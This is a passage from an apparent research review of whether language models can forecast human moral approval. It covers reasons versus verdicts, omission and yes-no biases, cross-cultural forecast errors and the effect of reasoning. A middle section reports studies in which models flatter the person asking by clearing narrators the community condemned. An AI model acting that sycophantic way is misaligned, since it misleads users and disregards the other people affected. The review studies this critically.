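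This argument has less force for an approval predictor. A developer can check a few hundred forecasts against human ratings and then rely on the model for millions more, provided that the later cases resemble the ones checked. But it is hard to know which cases count as similar. Schröder and colleagues argue that language models generalise to similar strings of words, but not necessarily to similar meanings. On that view, a developer who checked forecasts about wrongfully convicted prisoners would have wrongly trusted the model's forecasts about rightfully convicted ones. Dillion's results suggest that newer models depend less on wording, but a developer would still do well to include pairs of scenarios with similar wording but different meanings.

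### The same verdict for different reasons

A model that matches people's verdicts on new cases may still give different reasons for them. In *Agreement Is Not Alignment*, from August 2026, Octavian Machidon and colleagues at the University of Ljubljana compared both verdicts and reasons. They chose 500 items from ETHICS, 100 from each of its five parts, leaving out any that a reader could settle from the facts or a few key words. Three people from a pool of five labelled each item. For everyday morality, duties and justice, the labellers also chose their reasons from a fixed list. If they judged an everyday action wrong, they could tick any of ten principles, such as avoiding harm, telling the truth, keeping promises and showing respect. Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro, ChatGPT 5.2 and four smaller open models did the same task.

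The three leading models matched the majority label on 88.3 to 88.9% of items, with kappas of about 0.85. Two people agreed with each other on 88.1%. The models seem to have reached the human level, but a majority is easier to match than an individual. With three annotators and two possible labels, the 88.1% implies that the annotators split two to one on about 18% of items. A typical annotator therefore disagreed with the majority only 6% of the time. (This comparison favours the annotators, whose own votes helped to make up the majority.)

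To compare ticked principles, Machidon and colleagues divided the number both raters ticked by the number at least one rater ticked. If one rater ticks harm and honesty and the other ticks harm and respect, the overlap is 1/3. Where raters could choose only one reason, the table gives the share of matching choices.

| | Two people | A model and a person | Two leading models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Principles, everyday morality | 0.420 | 0.350 | 0.687 |
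| Principles, duties | 0.265 | 0.235 | 0.478 |
| Main reason, duties | 0.632 | 0.537 | 0.767 |
| Main reason, justice | 0.727 | 0.648 | 0.760 |

A model's reasons overlapped with a person's by 0.350, while two people's overlapped by only 0.420. In each row, a model's reasons matched a person's 83 to 89% as well as another person's did, even with the weaker open models included. The typical gap is modest, and it matters mainly because the models' reasons differ from people's in consistent ways and the leading models agree with one another far more than people do.

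People and models differed most clearly on excuses. In one item, someone asks, "Aren't you supposed to pay with cash at the toll booth?" and the driver answers that the car is stolen. Everyone rejected the excuse, but two of the three people marked it as irrelevant, presumably because stealing a car has no bearing on how to pay a toll, while every model marked it as morally wrong. Across all the excuses, people most often chose "irrelevant" (37.9%), while the leading models most often chose "morally wrong" (57.0%). People cited keeping promises more than any other principle in these cases, and the models cited it much less. For everyday wrongs, respect made up 25.7% of the principles the leading models ticked, compared with 18.4% for people.

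A model's accuracy on verdicts was a poor guide to how closely its reasons matched the annotators' reasons. Claude and Gemini matched the majority label almost equally often, but Gemini's mix of reasons was considerably further from that of the annotators. The five annotators all had broadly Central European backgrounds, so another group might have given a different mix.

In *Human-like moral judgments conceal divergent motive attributions in large language models*, Wu and Dreher (2026) found a similar pattern in judgments of a person's motives. In their scenario, a doctor either stays silent about fraudulent billing or reports it to the hospital, a regulator or a newspaper. Five models, answering as simulated participants, generally gave better ratings to a doctor who reported the fraud, as people did. But people rated the whistleblower's desire to help others about the same as the silent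 doctor's (a change of −0.01 on a six-point scale), and rated the whistleblower as 0.66 points more hostile to colleagues. Every model rated the whistleblower as more eager to help, by 0.65 to 3.52 points, and the models' hostility ratings changed by between −0.38 and 0.49 points. Rescaling the ratings wouldn't remove these differences, because the models linked reporting to different motives than people did.

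### What a stated reason is worth

A language model's explanation is predicted text, like everything else it writes. After a model calls the toll-booth excuse "morally wrong," a reason that mentions theft is a plausible continuation whether or not the theft affected the verdict. Machidon and colleagues therefore treat the models' choices as expressed reasons and draw no conclusions about what caused the verdicts.

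There is some evidence that the reasons a model gives don't always match its decisions. In *Reasoning or Rhetoric?* (2026), some models gave justifications typical of an advanced stage of moral development for choices typical of an early one. None of the 69 papers that Snoswell and colleagues surveyed had checked whether a model's justifications were the real basis of its verdicts. The human reasons in these comparisons are an uncertain standard too. The psychologist Jonathan Haidt has argued that people often reach moral verdicts by intuition and find the reasons afterwards.

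Researchers can look inside a model instead of relying on its explanations, but this can also mislead them. Liga and colleagues searched for features, recurring patterns in a model's internal activity, that were present for moral prompts and absent for neutral ones. The features they found responded mostly to the word "morally" or "ethically" at the end of the prompt, and much less to what the phrase described. A researcher who had tested only prompts with one of those words could easily have mistaken these features for a representation of right and wrong.

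A better test is to change the supposed reason and see whether the verdict changes. Liga and colleagues did this with their pairs of nearly identical phrases. The attention heads that affected the verdict attended to the words that differed and to the word "morally". So even these small models can pick out the important word in a short, clear phrase, and they probably don't judge only by the overall wording.

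Differences in reasons matter for prediction because they can lead to different verdicts when the case changes. Someone who rejects the driver's excuse as irrelevant will also reject an innocent excuse that has nothing to do with the toll, but a model that rejects it because of the theft might accept the innocent one. In another of Machidon's items, someone who is supposed to walk the dog soon replies that they walked him yesterday. All three people rejected this reply as irrelevant. Several models also rejected it but labeled it morally wrong, and one of the open models accepted it. A single item proves little, but accepting the reply is the kind of error one would expect from a model whose verdicts depend more on wrongdoing than on relevance.

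The practical effect may often be small. In the whistleblower study, each extra point of perceived hostility went with a fall of about 0.14 points in people's rating of the doctor's character, and with a change of between −0.07 and 0.01 in most of the models' ratings. If people learned that the doctor was acting out of revenge, they might rate the doctor's hostility three points higher. If those associations held, their character rating would then fall by about 0.4 points on the six-point scale, and most of the models' ratings would fall by 0.2 at most. The models' resulting error of 0.2 points or more would matter only if the case was already close to a cutoff.

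### Noticing what matters

Snoswell and colleagues object more broadly to tests that compare verdicts, because a typical scenario is only a few sentences long and its writer has already left out almost everything morally irrelevant. They compare this to doing 99% of the work for the model and grading it on the remaining 1%. An AI agent that handles someone's email would have to notice the one message in hundreds that makes an otherwise ordinary request harmful. By their count, only one of the 69 papers gave models a raw stream of information, and only three tested whether a model could tell that it needed to know more.

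Kilov and colleagues directly tested whether models notice what matters morally. Six models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, answered questions about 12 published scenarios and then about 12 new ones from an unpublished collection. The new scenarios included irrelevant details and used less morally loaded language. Nearly 600 people in each experiment compared pairs of answers without being told which came from a model, and chose the one that better identified what mattered morally.

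Four models did better than members of the public on the published scenarios and none did worse, but on the new ones none did better and three did worse. The differences were not large. By the Bradley-Terry formula, which Kilov and colleagues used and preference models also use, their weakest model at noticing, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, would beat the public's answer about 41% of the time. The human answers also had an advantage, because the researchers had picked the best of several for each scenario. The new scenarios were more cluttered as well as unpublished, so the experiment can't separate the effect of memorised cases from the effect of irrelevant detail. No model did significantly worse than the public at drawing an overall conclusion.

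A fair reply is that an approval predictor only has to get the verdict right. Kilov and colleagues point out that a system that perfectly predicted people's answers to maths questions would reproduce their mistakes, and so wouldn't be good at maths. But a predictor of people's answers should reproduce their mistakes. Drexler's claim is about forecasting approval, which a model with no moral understanding of its own could do well.

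A forecast of approval for the pesticide plan is useful only if the description being judged mentions the bees, so someone or something still has to notice them. Drexler's 2019 report for the Future of Humanity Institute assigns part of this work to the predictor. In the section on design, Drexler wanted models of human concerns to ensure that "important considerations are not overlooked", and models of disapproval to rule out designs with predictable but unacceptable side effects. A high score on one-sentence scenarios is little evidence that a model can do either. A developer could test whether a model notices such details by giving it a forty-page plan that mentions the bees once, in an appendix, and comparing its forecast with the verdicts of people who had read a summary that put the bees first.

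## In which directions do the errors run?

A developer can reduce a model's random errors by averaging many answers, but averaging doesn't remove errors that all run in the same direction. If answers scatter around a wrong value, the average of n independent answers has an expected squared error of

bias² + variance / n

Suppose a model rates interventions half a point too low on average, and its individual answers vary around that average with a standard deviation of one point. One answer then has an expected squared error of 0.25 + 1, or 1.25. Averaging 25 answers reduces this to 0.29, but averaging more can't reduce it below 0.25, because the bias remains. Adding other companies' models helps only if their biases differ, and on everyday norms the leading models tended to make the same errors.

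The damage depends on how the bias varies between options. A model that rates everything half a point too low still puts the options in the right order, but one that underrates only interventions can reverse their order. Suppose people would rate reporting a colleague's mistake at 6.0 and keeping quiet at 5.7. A model that takes half a point off every intervention would rate them 5.5 and 5.7. A planner that relied on it would keep quiet, and would make the same kind of mistake in every similar case.

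### A preference for doing nothing

*Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making* (Cheung, Maier and Lieder, 2025) found a bias of roughly this kind. The study gave 22 dilemmas to a representative sample of 285 Americans and to four models that are now old: GPT-4-turbo, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 and Llama 3.1. Thirteen of the dilemmas were moral, such as whether to blow the whistle on unethical practices. The other nine set self-interest against the common good, such as whether to save water in a drought.

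People often judge harm caused by acting more harshly than the same harm allowed by doing nothing, which psychologists call omission bias. *New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice* (Dolan, 2025) reports that the models had a stronger version of this bias. In the moral dilemmas, they endorsed inaction more often than people did, whether or not the action would have broken a moral rule.

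The nine other dilemmas show how two biases can cancel each other out. 404 Media's *Fine-Tuning LLMs For ‘Good’ Behavior Makes Them More Likely To Say No* reports that people chose the altruistic option about half the time, whether or not it required action. The models also chose it about half the time when it required action, but 99.25% of the time when it didn't. These figures would fit a model that leans about 25 points towards altruism and about 25 points towards inaction. The two biases offset each other when the altruistic option requires action, and add up when it doesn't. An experiment that only included dilemmas where altruism required action would have found a near-perfect match with people.

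*The Greatest Good Benchmark* (2025) provides separate evidence for the lean towards altruism. It compared 15 models with ordinary people and found that most of the models were strongly inclined towards impartial beneficence, the view that a stranger's welfare matters as much as a friend's. Models don't seem to favour either rules or consequences as consistently. *Comparing AI and human moral reasoning* (Barabadi, Fotuhabadi and colleagues, 2026) tested ChatGPT and Claude Sonnet on 12 dilemmas that 1,675 Iranians had answered in earlier studies. Both models kept to a moral rule in some scenarios and broke it for a better outcome in others, so a developer couldn't correct them with a single adjustment.

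Cheung and colleagues asked the models either to give advice, which is the model's own verdict, or to answer as a participant in the study. Answering as a participant is closer to a prediction, and Dolan reports that the biases appeared with different prompting methods. But the models still had to give one person's answer rather than estimate the share of people who would choose each option, and Dillion and colleagues got much better results from GPT-5 by asking for the shares directly. So omission bias may also affect forecasts of those shares, but this experiment doesn't show whether it does.

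### Answering "no" to opposite questions

The models also tended to answer "no" however the researchers phrased the question, a bias people hardly share. 404 Media illustrates this with someone who is on an important call when their roommate has a serious problem. The first three questions below follow its example, and the fourth completes the set.

| Situation | Question | What "no" means |
|---|---|---|
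| You are on the call | Do you leave to help? | Stay on the call |
| You are on the call | Do you stay on the call rather than help? | Leave and help |
| You are with your roommate before the call | Do you go to the call? | Stay and help |
| You are with your roommate before the call | Do you stay and help rather than go? | Go to the call |

The first two questions offer a choice between the same two acts, so someone who answers "no" to one should answer "yes" to the other. A model that answers "no" to both has recommended both staying on the call and leaving it. The full set also separates the two biases, because a model that always favours inaction would answer no, yes, no, yes, while a model that only favours the word "no" would answer "no" four times.

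In scenarios adapted from a Reddit forum, answers to opposite phrasings differed by 4.6 percentage points on average for people and by 9.8 to 33.7 points for the models. An earlier version of the paper, *Large Language Models Amplify Human Biases in Moral Decision-Making*, lists GPT-4o as an exception to the tendency to answer "no" in moral dilemmas.

A developer who knows about this bias can mostly cancel it by asking the question both ways. Suppose a model answers "yes" 40% of the time when asked whether to leave the call, and 20% of the time when asked whether to stay. The first result puts support for leaving at 40%, and the second puts it at 80%. If the pull towards "no" is equally strong in both, the average of 60% is the better estimate. Asking only the first question a hundred times would have produced a very stable 40%, and the developer would have wrongly recommended staying.

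### What post-training contributes

To find out where the biases came from, Cheung and colleagues compared three versions of Llama 3.1: the base model, Meta's chatbot and Centaur, which was trained on psychology experiments. According to Dolan, the chatbot had strong omission and yes-no biases, while the other two had neither. Centaur had also gone through further training, so its result suggests that the biases came from something specific to making a chatbot rather than from further training in general.

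The comparison is the most direct evidence on the cause, but it covers only one family of models, and a base model that answered at random would also show no bias. Maier told Dolan that asking people how much they like a model's answers isn't enough to detect such biases. This makes sense if raters see one answer at a time, because each "no" can look reasonable until someone compares it with the other.

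*Evaluating LLM Responses to Moral Scenarios* (2024) offers similar evidence. Most of the models it tested gave mixed answers when neither option was clearly right. Four large proprietary models with extensive training on human preferences instead answered confidently and consistently, and made similar choices. This doesn't prove that the training was the cause, since those models also differed from the rest in other ways. Whatever the cause, averaging the four models' answers would have done little to remove a leaning they shared.

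### The yes-no bias in newer models

In *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment*, Huang (2026) tested ten models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google on 20 dilemmas, nearly all with the same story texts that Cheung's group used. Huang changed one word in each question, from "approve" to "oppose", and swapped the order of "yes" and "no" in the prompt. The order matters, since a model may seem to favour "no" only because it comes last.

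The results varied widely between models. On a scale from −1 (always answering "no") to 1 (always answering "yes"), Claude Sonnet 4.5 without reasoning scored −0.91, although it gave fewer usable answers than planned. The word itself accounted for −0.70 of this and the order for −0.21. GPT-5.6 Luna, a newer model, scored −0.08.

Luna was less neutral than that score suggests. When it had to answer with letters, it leaned by 0.42 towards whichever letter stood for the affirmative answer. But when Huang replaced the "approve" or "oppose" questions with questions about two alternative actions, the lean shrank to between 0.07 and 0.13, which was too small to distinguish from zero. A correction worked out for one wording may therefore not suit another.

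Newer models don't all lean towards "no", so a mixed panel of models might cancel some of this bias. Avoiding yes-or-no questions would be simpler. Huang also asked the models to rate how acceptable each option was and to describe in their own words what they would do. Two other models classified the written decisions and agreed with each other 99.3% of the time. For a typical model, these decisions and its ratings had a correlation of 0.87 across the dilemmas. The yes-no bias is therefore probably much smaller in the moral-rating studies that use numerical scales, though a scale wouldn't remove a preference for inaction.

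The bias mattered most where a model was close to undecided, much as Oh and Demberg had found with format changes. A planner would therefore get the least reliable answers in close cases, where it most needed help.

Huang asked the models only for their own verdicts. The answers show that the bias persists in some models from 2025 and 2026, but not whether it would distort a forecast of how many people approve. The main comparison also didn't include base models, so it can't confirm the explanation based on post-training.

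### Siding with the person who asks

On Reddit's forum "Am I the Asshole?", people describe a conflict they were part of and ask whether they were in the wrong. Other users reply and vote on the replies, which gives researchers thousands of real conflicts, each with a community verdict.

*Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) tested 11 models on 2,000 posts whose writers the forum had judged to be in the wrong. On average, the models cleared the writer in 51% of cases.

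That figure alone doesn't establish a bias in the writer's favour. The forum had condemned every writer in the sample, so a model could only err by being too lenient, and one that guessed at random would have cleared about half of them. Cheng and colleagues' results on ordinary requests for advice are better evidence, because the human answers there endorsed the asker's action only some of the time. Among answers that took a clear position, the models' rate of endorsement was 47% higher than the human rate. The overall difference was 49% in the 2026 version, published in *Science*.

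A stronger test is to give a model the same story from both sides. In one version of a story, a 15-year-old is angry that their mother went out for drinks without making dinner. In the other, the mother asks whether she was wrong to go out for a much-needed evening with colleagues. Klem and Peters (2026), in *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models*, gave 1,000 such pairs to four models and counted how often each model found neither narrator at fault. Tossing a coin for each narrator would give that result 25% of the time.

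DeepSeek-V4-Flash cleared both narrators in 82.3% of the pairs through the API, the connection software uses to send requests to a model. A model that ignored the details and cleared 91% of all narrators would get about the same result (0.91 × 0.91 = 0.83). On DeepSeek's public website, the rate of clearing both was only 43.0%. ChatGPT-5.3 differed in the opposite direction, clearing both narrators 24.2 percentage points more often on the website than through the API. Companies can add instructions and other features to their websites, but the experiment can't identify which of these made the difference. Bias measured through one route isn't a sound basis for correcting answers from the other.

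Some of this leniency may be reasonable, because each narrator chooses which details to tell. The mother's version makes the evening sound deserved, and people who had read only her side might clear her too. A fair human benchmark would use separate groups who each read one version. Telling the story in the third person would also help separate leniency towards the asker from leniency towards everybody.

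Politeness can raise scores on some of the other measures. *Receptiveness, Not Sycophancy* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers made human replies more receptive, for example by acknowledging the other person's point of view, without changing their conclusions. The replies then scored higher on common measures of sycophancy. An answer's verdict is more useful for predicting approval than how gently the answer is worded.

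### What the same models can predict about other people

In these tests, the models gave the asker their own conclusions. The researchers didn't ask the models to predict how the forum would vote. An experiment in *Mitigating Social Sycophancy via Pluralistic Preference Optimization* (Hatgis-Kessell, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) suggests that this difference matters.

The training started with Qwen3-8B, a small open model that cleared 75.0% of the writers the forum had condemned. For each conflict, a frozen copy of the model listed the other people whom the advice might affect. The model wrote several possible answers, and the copy predicted whether the asker and each of these people would find each answer acceptable. Training then favoured answers that everyone would accept over answers that at least one person would reject. Afterwards, the model cleared 34.1% of the condemned writers. Given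 each side of a conflict separately, it cleared both narrators in 26.6% of cases, down from 62.9%.

The training signal came from the model's own predictions, without human labels or help from a stronger model. So Qwen3-8B could already predict fairly well that other people would object, but made little use of those predictions when it gave its own verdict. The researchers didn't check the predictions against the real people in each story, so this evidence is indirect. But the training doesn't seem to have made models condemn everyone. On general advice questions, where the aim was to match how often people endorse actions, the average gap fell from 17.8 to 8.0 percentage points.

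Post-training probably causes at least part of the leniency. In two experiments by Cheng and colleagues, 1,604 participants rated flattering answers about 9% higher in quality than answers that challenged them. A company that trains on such ratings would reward leniency without intending to. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues also cite work in which training models to sound warm and friendly made them more sycophantic. Neither finding comes from comparing a base model with its finished chatbot, the comparison Cheung's group made for the other biases.

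Drexler's proposal requires a planner to predict whether everyone affected will accept an action, but a preference model learns to predict whether the person asking will like an answer. Someone who asks for reassurance about a selfish plan may like an answer that endorses it, even if the other people affected would reject the plan. A model that gets better at predicting the asker's reaction could therefore get worse at predicting theirs. A developer could reduce the problem by removing any hint of whose plan it is and asking the model how uninvolved people would judge it.

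### Reporting a friend

The six models in *Machine Behavior in Relational Moral Dilemmas*, from April 2026, favoured reporting a crime in more than 90% of cases on average, both as the right thing to do and as their own choice. They predicted that people would report it in only about half of cases, and less often when the offender was a friend or relative.

The researchers compared the predictions with the answers of four human annotators on 80 cases. The results show again how a model can get the order right and the level wrong:

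| Model | Rank correlation with annotators | Mean absolute error (scale 0 to 1) |
|---|---|---|
| o3-mini | 0.953 | 0.155 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 0.939 | 0.168 |
| Qwen3 30B | 0.967 | 0.191 |
| GPT-5 mini | 0.938 | 0.304 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.886 | 0.314 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 0.976 | 0.389 |

In *Machine Behavior in Relational Moral Dilemmas*, Claude 3.5 Haiku came closest to the annotators' ordering but had the largest error. Random mistakes of that size would have disrupted the ordering, so most of its error must have been systematic. The average error is 0.254 in the paper's table, or about one annotator in four, but 0.227 in its text.

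This is a shaky test of the predictions, though. The annotators judged whether each case *should* be reported, while the models predicted whether people *do* report such cases. Someone may think a theft should be reported and still expect most people to protect a brother who stole. Some of the apparent error could therefore be a difference between what people approve of and what they do. The annotators were also unanimous in only 61% of cases.

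The gap between verdicts and predictions doesn't show which is closer to human approval. If most people think reporting a relative is right but wouldn't do it themselves, the models' verdicts would be the better guide. If people think loyalty can excuse silence, those verdicts are too strict. To find out which is true, researchers would have to ask the models what share of people would approve of reporting, and ask a large sample of people whether they approve of it.

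The evidence on post-training is also incomplete. The researchers tested four versions of the open model OLMo, in two sizes, trained either to follow instructions or to reason at length. The predicted rate of reporting ranged from 11% to 78%, so training and size together can have a large effect on the forecasts. But all four versions had gone through post-training, and without a base model to compare them with, nobody can tell whether post-training created the gap.

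### Does reasoning bring verdicts closer to people's?

Many models can now reason in writing before they answer, and an early comparison gave mixed results on whether this corrects hasty verdicts. *Does a Smarter ChatGPT Become More Utilitarian?* reports 1,000 answers from GPT-4o and 1,000 from o1-mini, a reasoning model, to each of two dilemmas. In one, pulling a lever diverts a runaway trolley so that it kills one person instead of several. In the other, the only way to stop the trolley is to push a man off a footbridge.

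| | GPT-4o: yes | GPT-4o: no | o1-mini: yes | o1-mini: no |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pull the lever | 41.5% | 30.7% | 99.2% | 0.0% |
| Push the man | 0.0% | 89.0% | 40.1% | 19.4% |

The remaining answers were evasive or refusals. Most people accept pulling the lever but reject pushing the man, so the reasoning model, o1-mini, was closer to the majority view on the lever and further from it on the footbridge. But GPT-4o and o1-mini are different models, so their training may explain the difference better than the reasoning does.

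*How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?*, from May 2026, avoids this problem by switching reasoning on and off in the same five models. Reasoning changed few verdicts across 100 scenarios: 1% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash, 6% for GPT-5.5, 8% for DeepSeek-V3.1 and 9% for Qwen3.5. The average length of reasoning ranged from 33 tokens for Claude to 2,639 for Qwen, so Claude's reasoning had little opportunity to change its verdicts.

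The scenarios had no human ratings, so the experiment can't show whether the changes brought the models closer to people. Even if reasoning had moved every changed verdict to the majority view, agreement with people on these scenarios would have risen by at most one to nine percentage points.

Across all 100 scenarios, reasoning hardly changed how much the five models agreed with one another. Krippendorff's alpha was 0.78 without reasoning and 0.79 with it. On the 21 scenarios where the models had disagreed without reasoning, the average number of pairs that agreed rose from 5.4 to 6.7 out of ten. But the researcher had chosen these scenarios for that disagreement, so some increase was likely by chance alone. On the other 79, all five models had agreed without reasoning, so agreement could only stay the same or fall. Models that share a bias could also converge on an answer that most people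 reject.

There is better evidence that reasoning reduces the influence of wording. In Huang's experiment, reasoning moved Claude Sonnet 4.5's yes-no score 0.70 closer to zero and Claude Opus 5's 0.28 closer. These models became more consistent, as a good predictor must be, but their verdicts could still differ from the public's. Reasoning didn't make every model more consistent. GPT-5.4 mini scored almost exactly zero without reasoning, 0.19 towards "yes" with a little reasoning, and 0.11 towards "yes" with a lot.

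## Whose approval do the models predict?

Much of the evidence about average judgments, including the test of everyday manners, comes from Americans. A model that predicts Americans' judgments may still be wrong about other people's. Similarly, the model that judged news summaries matched experts but not crowdworkers. Drexler's 2019 proposal required an approval model for broad use to account for such differences between people.

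Suppose a city wants to know how residents would rate a plan for a music festival in a park. It might need to predict the average rating, how divided residents would be, or how a particular resident who lives next to the park would rate the plan. A model may predict one of these well and the others badly, so each needs its own test.

### Country averages

In *Moral Stereotyping in Large Language Models* (*Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*, March 2026), Aliah Zewail and three other psychologists tested language models' predictions for 48 countries. They had survey answers from 90,802 people, who had rated statements about six moral values from 1 to 5: care, equality, proportionality (people getting what they deserve), loyalty, authority and purity. Dolan (2026), in *Scientists tested AI's moral compass*, reports that the researchers asked GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o how the average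 person in each country would answer, and repeated every question ten times. They ran similar tests on Meta's Llama models and Google's Gemini Pro.

*Do AI Systems Accurately Estimate Moral Diversity Around the Globe?* (Zewail, Figueroa and colleagues, 2026) reports that the models overestimated how strongly people in Western countries such as the United States, Canada and Australia hold moral values overall. They underestimated it for many other countries, including Nigeria, Morocco and Indonesia. The forecasts were still more accurate for Western societies, and they were least accurate for the Middle East. Purity was among the values the models underestimated in most countries. A system that used such forecasts to plan an event in Morocco might greatly underestimate how much people there would object to something they find degrading.

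Because these prompts asked for predictions, the errors can't simply be a chatbot's own opinions. To check whether English was the problem, Zewail's group surveyed another 4,666 people in nine countries in local languages such as Arabic, Spanish and Urdu, and prompted the models in the same languages. The models still underestimated the moral values of non-Western populations. A different moral questionnaire, with data from 63 countries, showed the same pattern. Vicario, Bilancini and Boncinelli (2026) found that a model's moral judgments varied with the language of the prompt, but that this variation didn't reproduce the real differences between countries.

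The human data also have weaknesses. Zewail's group collected the main sample online and adjusted for age and sex, but the sample may still include too many educated and well-connected people. People in some countries may also tend to choose high numbers on any questionnaire. A model should account for that habit when forecasting questionnaire answers, but a planner who wants to avoid offending people needs to know how much they actually care.

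### Do newer models do better?

The models Dolan names are all old. *Personalization, Personas, and Forecasting in Value Alignment* (Wedgwood, Thaker and colleagues, 2026) tested newer ones on 101 questions from the World Values Survey, a large international survey of people's beliefs. The test covered the United States and 12 other countries. Each model first answered in English with no country mentioned. In other prompts, the researchers told it to answer as if it came from, say, Jordan, or asked how it thought someone from Jordan would answer. The table gives the average distance between the models' answers and people's real answers, on a scale from 0 to 1.

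| Model | Own verdict | Role-play | Forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0.34 | 0.31 | 0.27 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.37 | 0.31 | 0.29 |
| Qwen3-235B | 0.32 | 0.30 | 0.28 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.31 | 0.29 | 0.29 |

Asking for a forecast worked best for every model except Claude, which did about as well when it played a role. Gemini gave usable answers to only 79% of the forecasting questions, partly because it often refused. The improvement from forecasting is further evidence that models can predict more than their own verdicts suggest.

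The remaining distances look large partly because Wedgwood and colleagues compared a single answer with the whole range of human answers, so the distances can't reach zero. If 62% of a country says yes and 38% says no, the best single answer is "yes", and its distance from the real split is 0.38. The distances therefore combine the models' mistakes with real disagreement among people.

The models' answers improved most on religion, and for countries such as Jordan, Egypt, India and China. They improved least for Britain, Canada and the United States. The default answers were further from Jordanian opinion than from British opinion, so there was more to correct, and the larger improvement doesn't mean the models predict Jordanians' answers better than Britons'. Questions about institutions were harder. GPT-5.4 failed to predict China's unusually high trust in institutions, and it predicted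 that Indians would trust their institutions far more than they reported.

Newer models can therefore predict some of the big contrasts between countries, but this test doesn't show that they have overcome the bias Zewail's group found, because it used different questions and a different measure. Building a model for a particular language doesn't necessarily make its predictions more accurate either. When asked for forecasts, Jais-2-8B, a small model for Arabic, moved slightly away from the real answers in the three Arab countries, while all four larger models moved closer. Its size may explain this better than its training data does.

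### What a correlation of 0.90 includes

Other tests against world surveys have given the same model very different scores. *Exploring Cultural Variations in Moral Judgments with Large Language Models* (Mohammadi, Papadopoulou and colleagues, 2025) compared models with average opinion on issues such as divorce, bribery and political violence. GPT-4o's ratings correlated at 0.50 with the World Values Survey, which covered 19 issues in 55 countries, and at 0.62 with a 2013 survey by the Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation. Many smaller models had correlations near or below zero.

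*EvalMORAAL* (Mohammadi, Giachanou and Bagheri, October 2025) reported correlations of 0.89 for GPT-4o and 0.90 for Claude 3 Opus on the same World Values Survey questions. The researchers used a new prompt that had the model recall a country's norms on the issue, reason about whether people in that culture would find the behaviour acceptable, and then give a score, and they averaged five such scores. Much of the jump from 0.50 to 0.89 probably comes from the better prompt.

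Some of the change between the two papers is harder to explain. Both also scored Llama-3.3-70B by comparing the probabilities it gave to opposite moral words in very similar sentences. Its correlation was 0.04 in the first paper and 0.66 in the second. Small differences in method seem to affect the correlation a great deal, so the exact values are not very reliable.

A correlation of 0.90 also reflects how well a model predicts differences between issues, not just between countries. Each data point is one issue in one country, and some issues attract more condemnation than others almost everywhere. If differences between issues account for 60% of the variation in the survey averages, a model that predicted each issue's world average for every country would reach a correlation of √0.6, or 0.77. A better test would check whether the model ranks the countries correctly on each issue separately.

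Accuracy again depended on the region. Across the 20 models in *EvalMORAAL*, the average correlation was 0.82 for Western regions and 0.61 for non-Western ones. Squaring these averages suggests that the models' scores accounted for roughly 67% of the variation in the West and 37% elsewhere. Mohammadi and colleagues counted refusals and "don't know" answers as neutral, which may distort the comparison. If many people in a country refuse to answer a question about homosexuality, the recorded average moves towards the middle, and a model that correctly predicts strong disapproval is scored as less accurate.

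### A model's own values and its forecasts

National averages can also hide a bias towards one side of a country's politics. Kirgis (2025), in *Differences in the Moral Foundations of Large Language Models*, gave 21 models 116 short descriptions of bad or odd behaviour, such as an employee joking with competitors about his company's terrible year. Each model rated, from 0 to 4, how wrong the behaviour was. Kirgis compared the ratings with those of a representative sample of Americans from a study published in 2015.

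Most models rated cruelty, unfairness and violations of liberty as worse than Americans did, and disloyalty, disobedience and violations of sanctity as less bad. According to moral foundations theory, American liberals put most weight on care and fairness, while conservatives also put a lot of weight on loyalty, authority and sanctity. So most models leaned liberal compared with the average American. Almost every company's larger and more capable models were further from the human average than its other models. Models from Meta, DeepSeek and xAI tended to be closer to it.

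Kirgis acknowledges that the results are preliminary and that the experiment can't identify where in training the differences arise. American opinion may also have changed since the human ratings were collected, which could explain some of the growing distance.

More importantly for Drexler's claim, Kirgis asked for the models' own verdicts, whereas Zewail's group asked for forecasts. Those forecasts tended to overestimate how much people in Western countries value authority. The comparison is loose because the questionnaires differ, but a model could easily rate disobedience as minor in its own verdicts and still overestimate how much it bothers Americans. A developer who saw only the verdicts might then adjust the forecasts upward, making the overestimate worse.

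The liberal lean also varies between language models. *AI Psychometrics* reports that earlier models put more weight on authority, loyalty and purity than politically moderate Americans did. A developer would need to check each new model with the kind of question it will answer in the finished system.

### The right majority and the wrong split

Many tests reduce human opinion to a majority label, which can make a very poor forecast look correct. Suppose 55% of people find an action acceptable and 45% don't:

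| Predicted share who find it acceptable | Majority label | Error in the share |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | Correct | 45 points |
| 55% | Correct | 0 points |
| 48% | Wrong | 7 points |

The first forecast gets full credit for its label, but a planner that relied on it would expect no objections, when nearly half the people affected would object. The last forecast gets no credit, even though a planner using it would correctly expect divided opinion.

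In *The Pluralistic Moral Gap*, first posted in July 2025, Giuseppe Russo and colleagues measured how far the share of approving verdicts from models differs from the share among people. They collected 1,618 real dilemmas from the Reddit forum "Am I the Asshole?", with 51,776 verdicts from commenters. To make it harder for models to rely on memory, they had GPT-4o-mini retell each story without the forum's language and dropped any story that it still recognised as coming from the forum. They then asked ten models for their own verdicts, as many times per dilemma as there were human verdicts.

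The models came close to matching the split in people's verdicts only when people largely agreed. On the most divided dilemmas, the GPT models were off by about 34 percentage points on the share of people who found the behaviour acceptable, often because they gave the same verdict, usually "acceptable", nearly every time. Across all the dilemmas, the best GPT models were off by about 25 points, and a panel combining all ten models was off by 22.

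These averages are worse than they seem. Russo and colleagues' dilemmas were spread evenly from near-ties to near-unanimity, so the typical majority was about 75%. A program that always predicted a 50–50 split, without reading the story, would also have missed by about 25 points.

The models' explanations were also less varied than people's. Ten values made up 81.6% of the models' mentions of values, while people's ten most common values made up 35.2% of theirs. Autonomy alone accounted for 22.3% of the models' mentions and 5.5% of people's.

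### Sampling from human values

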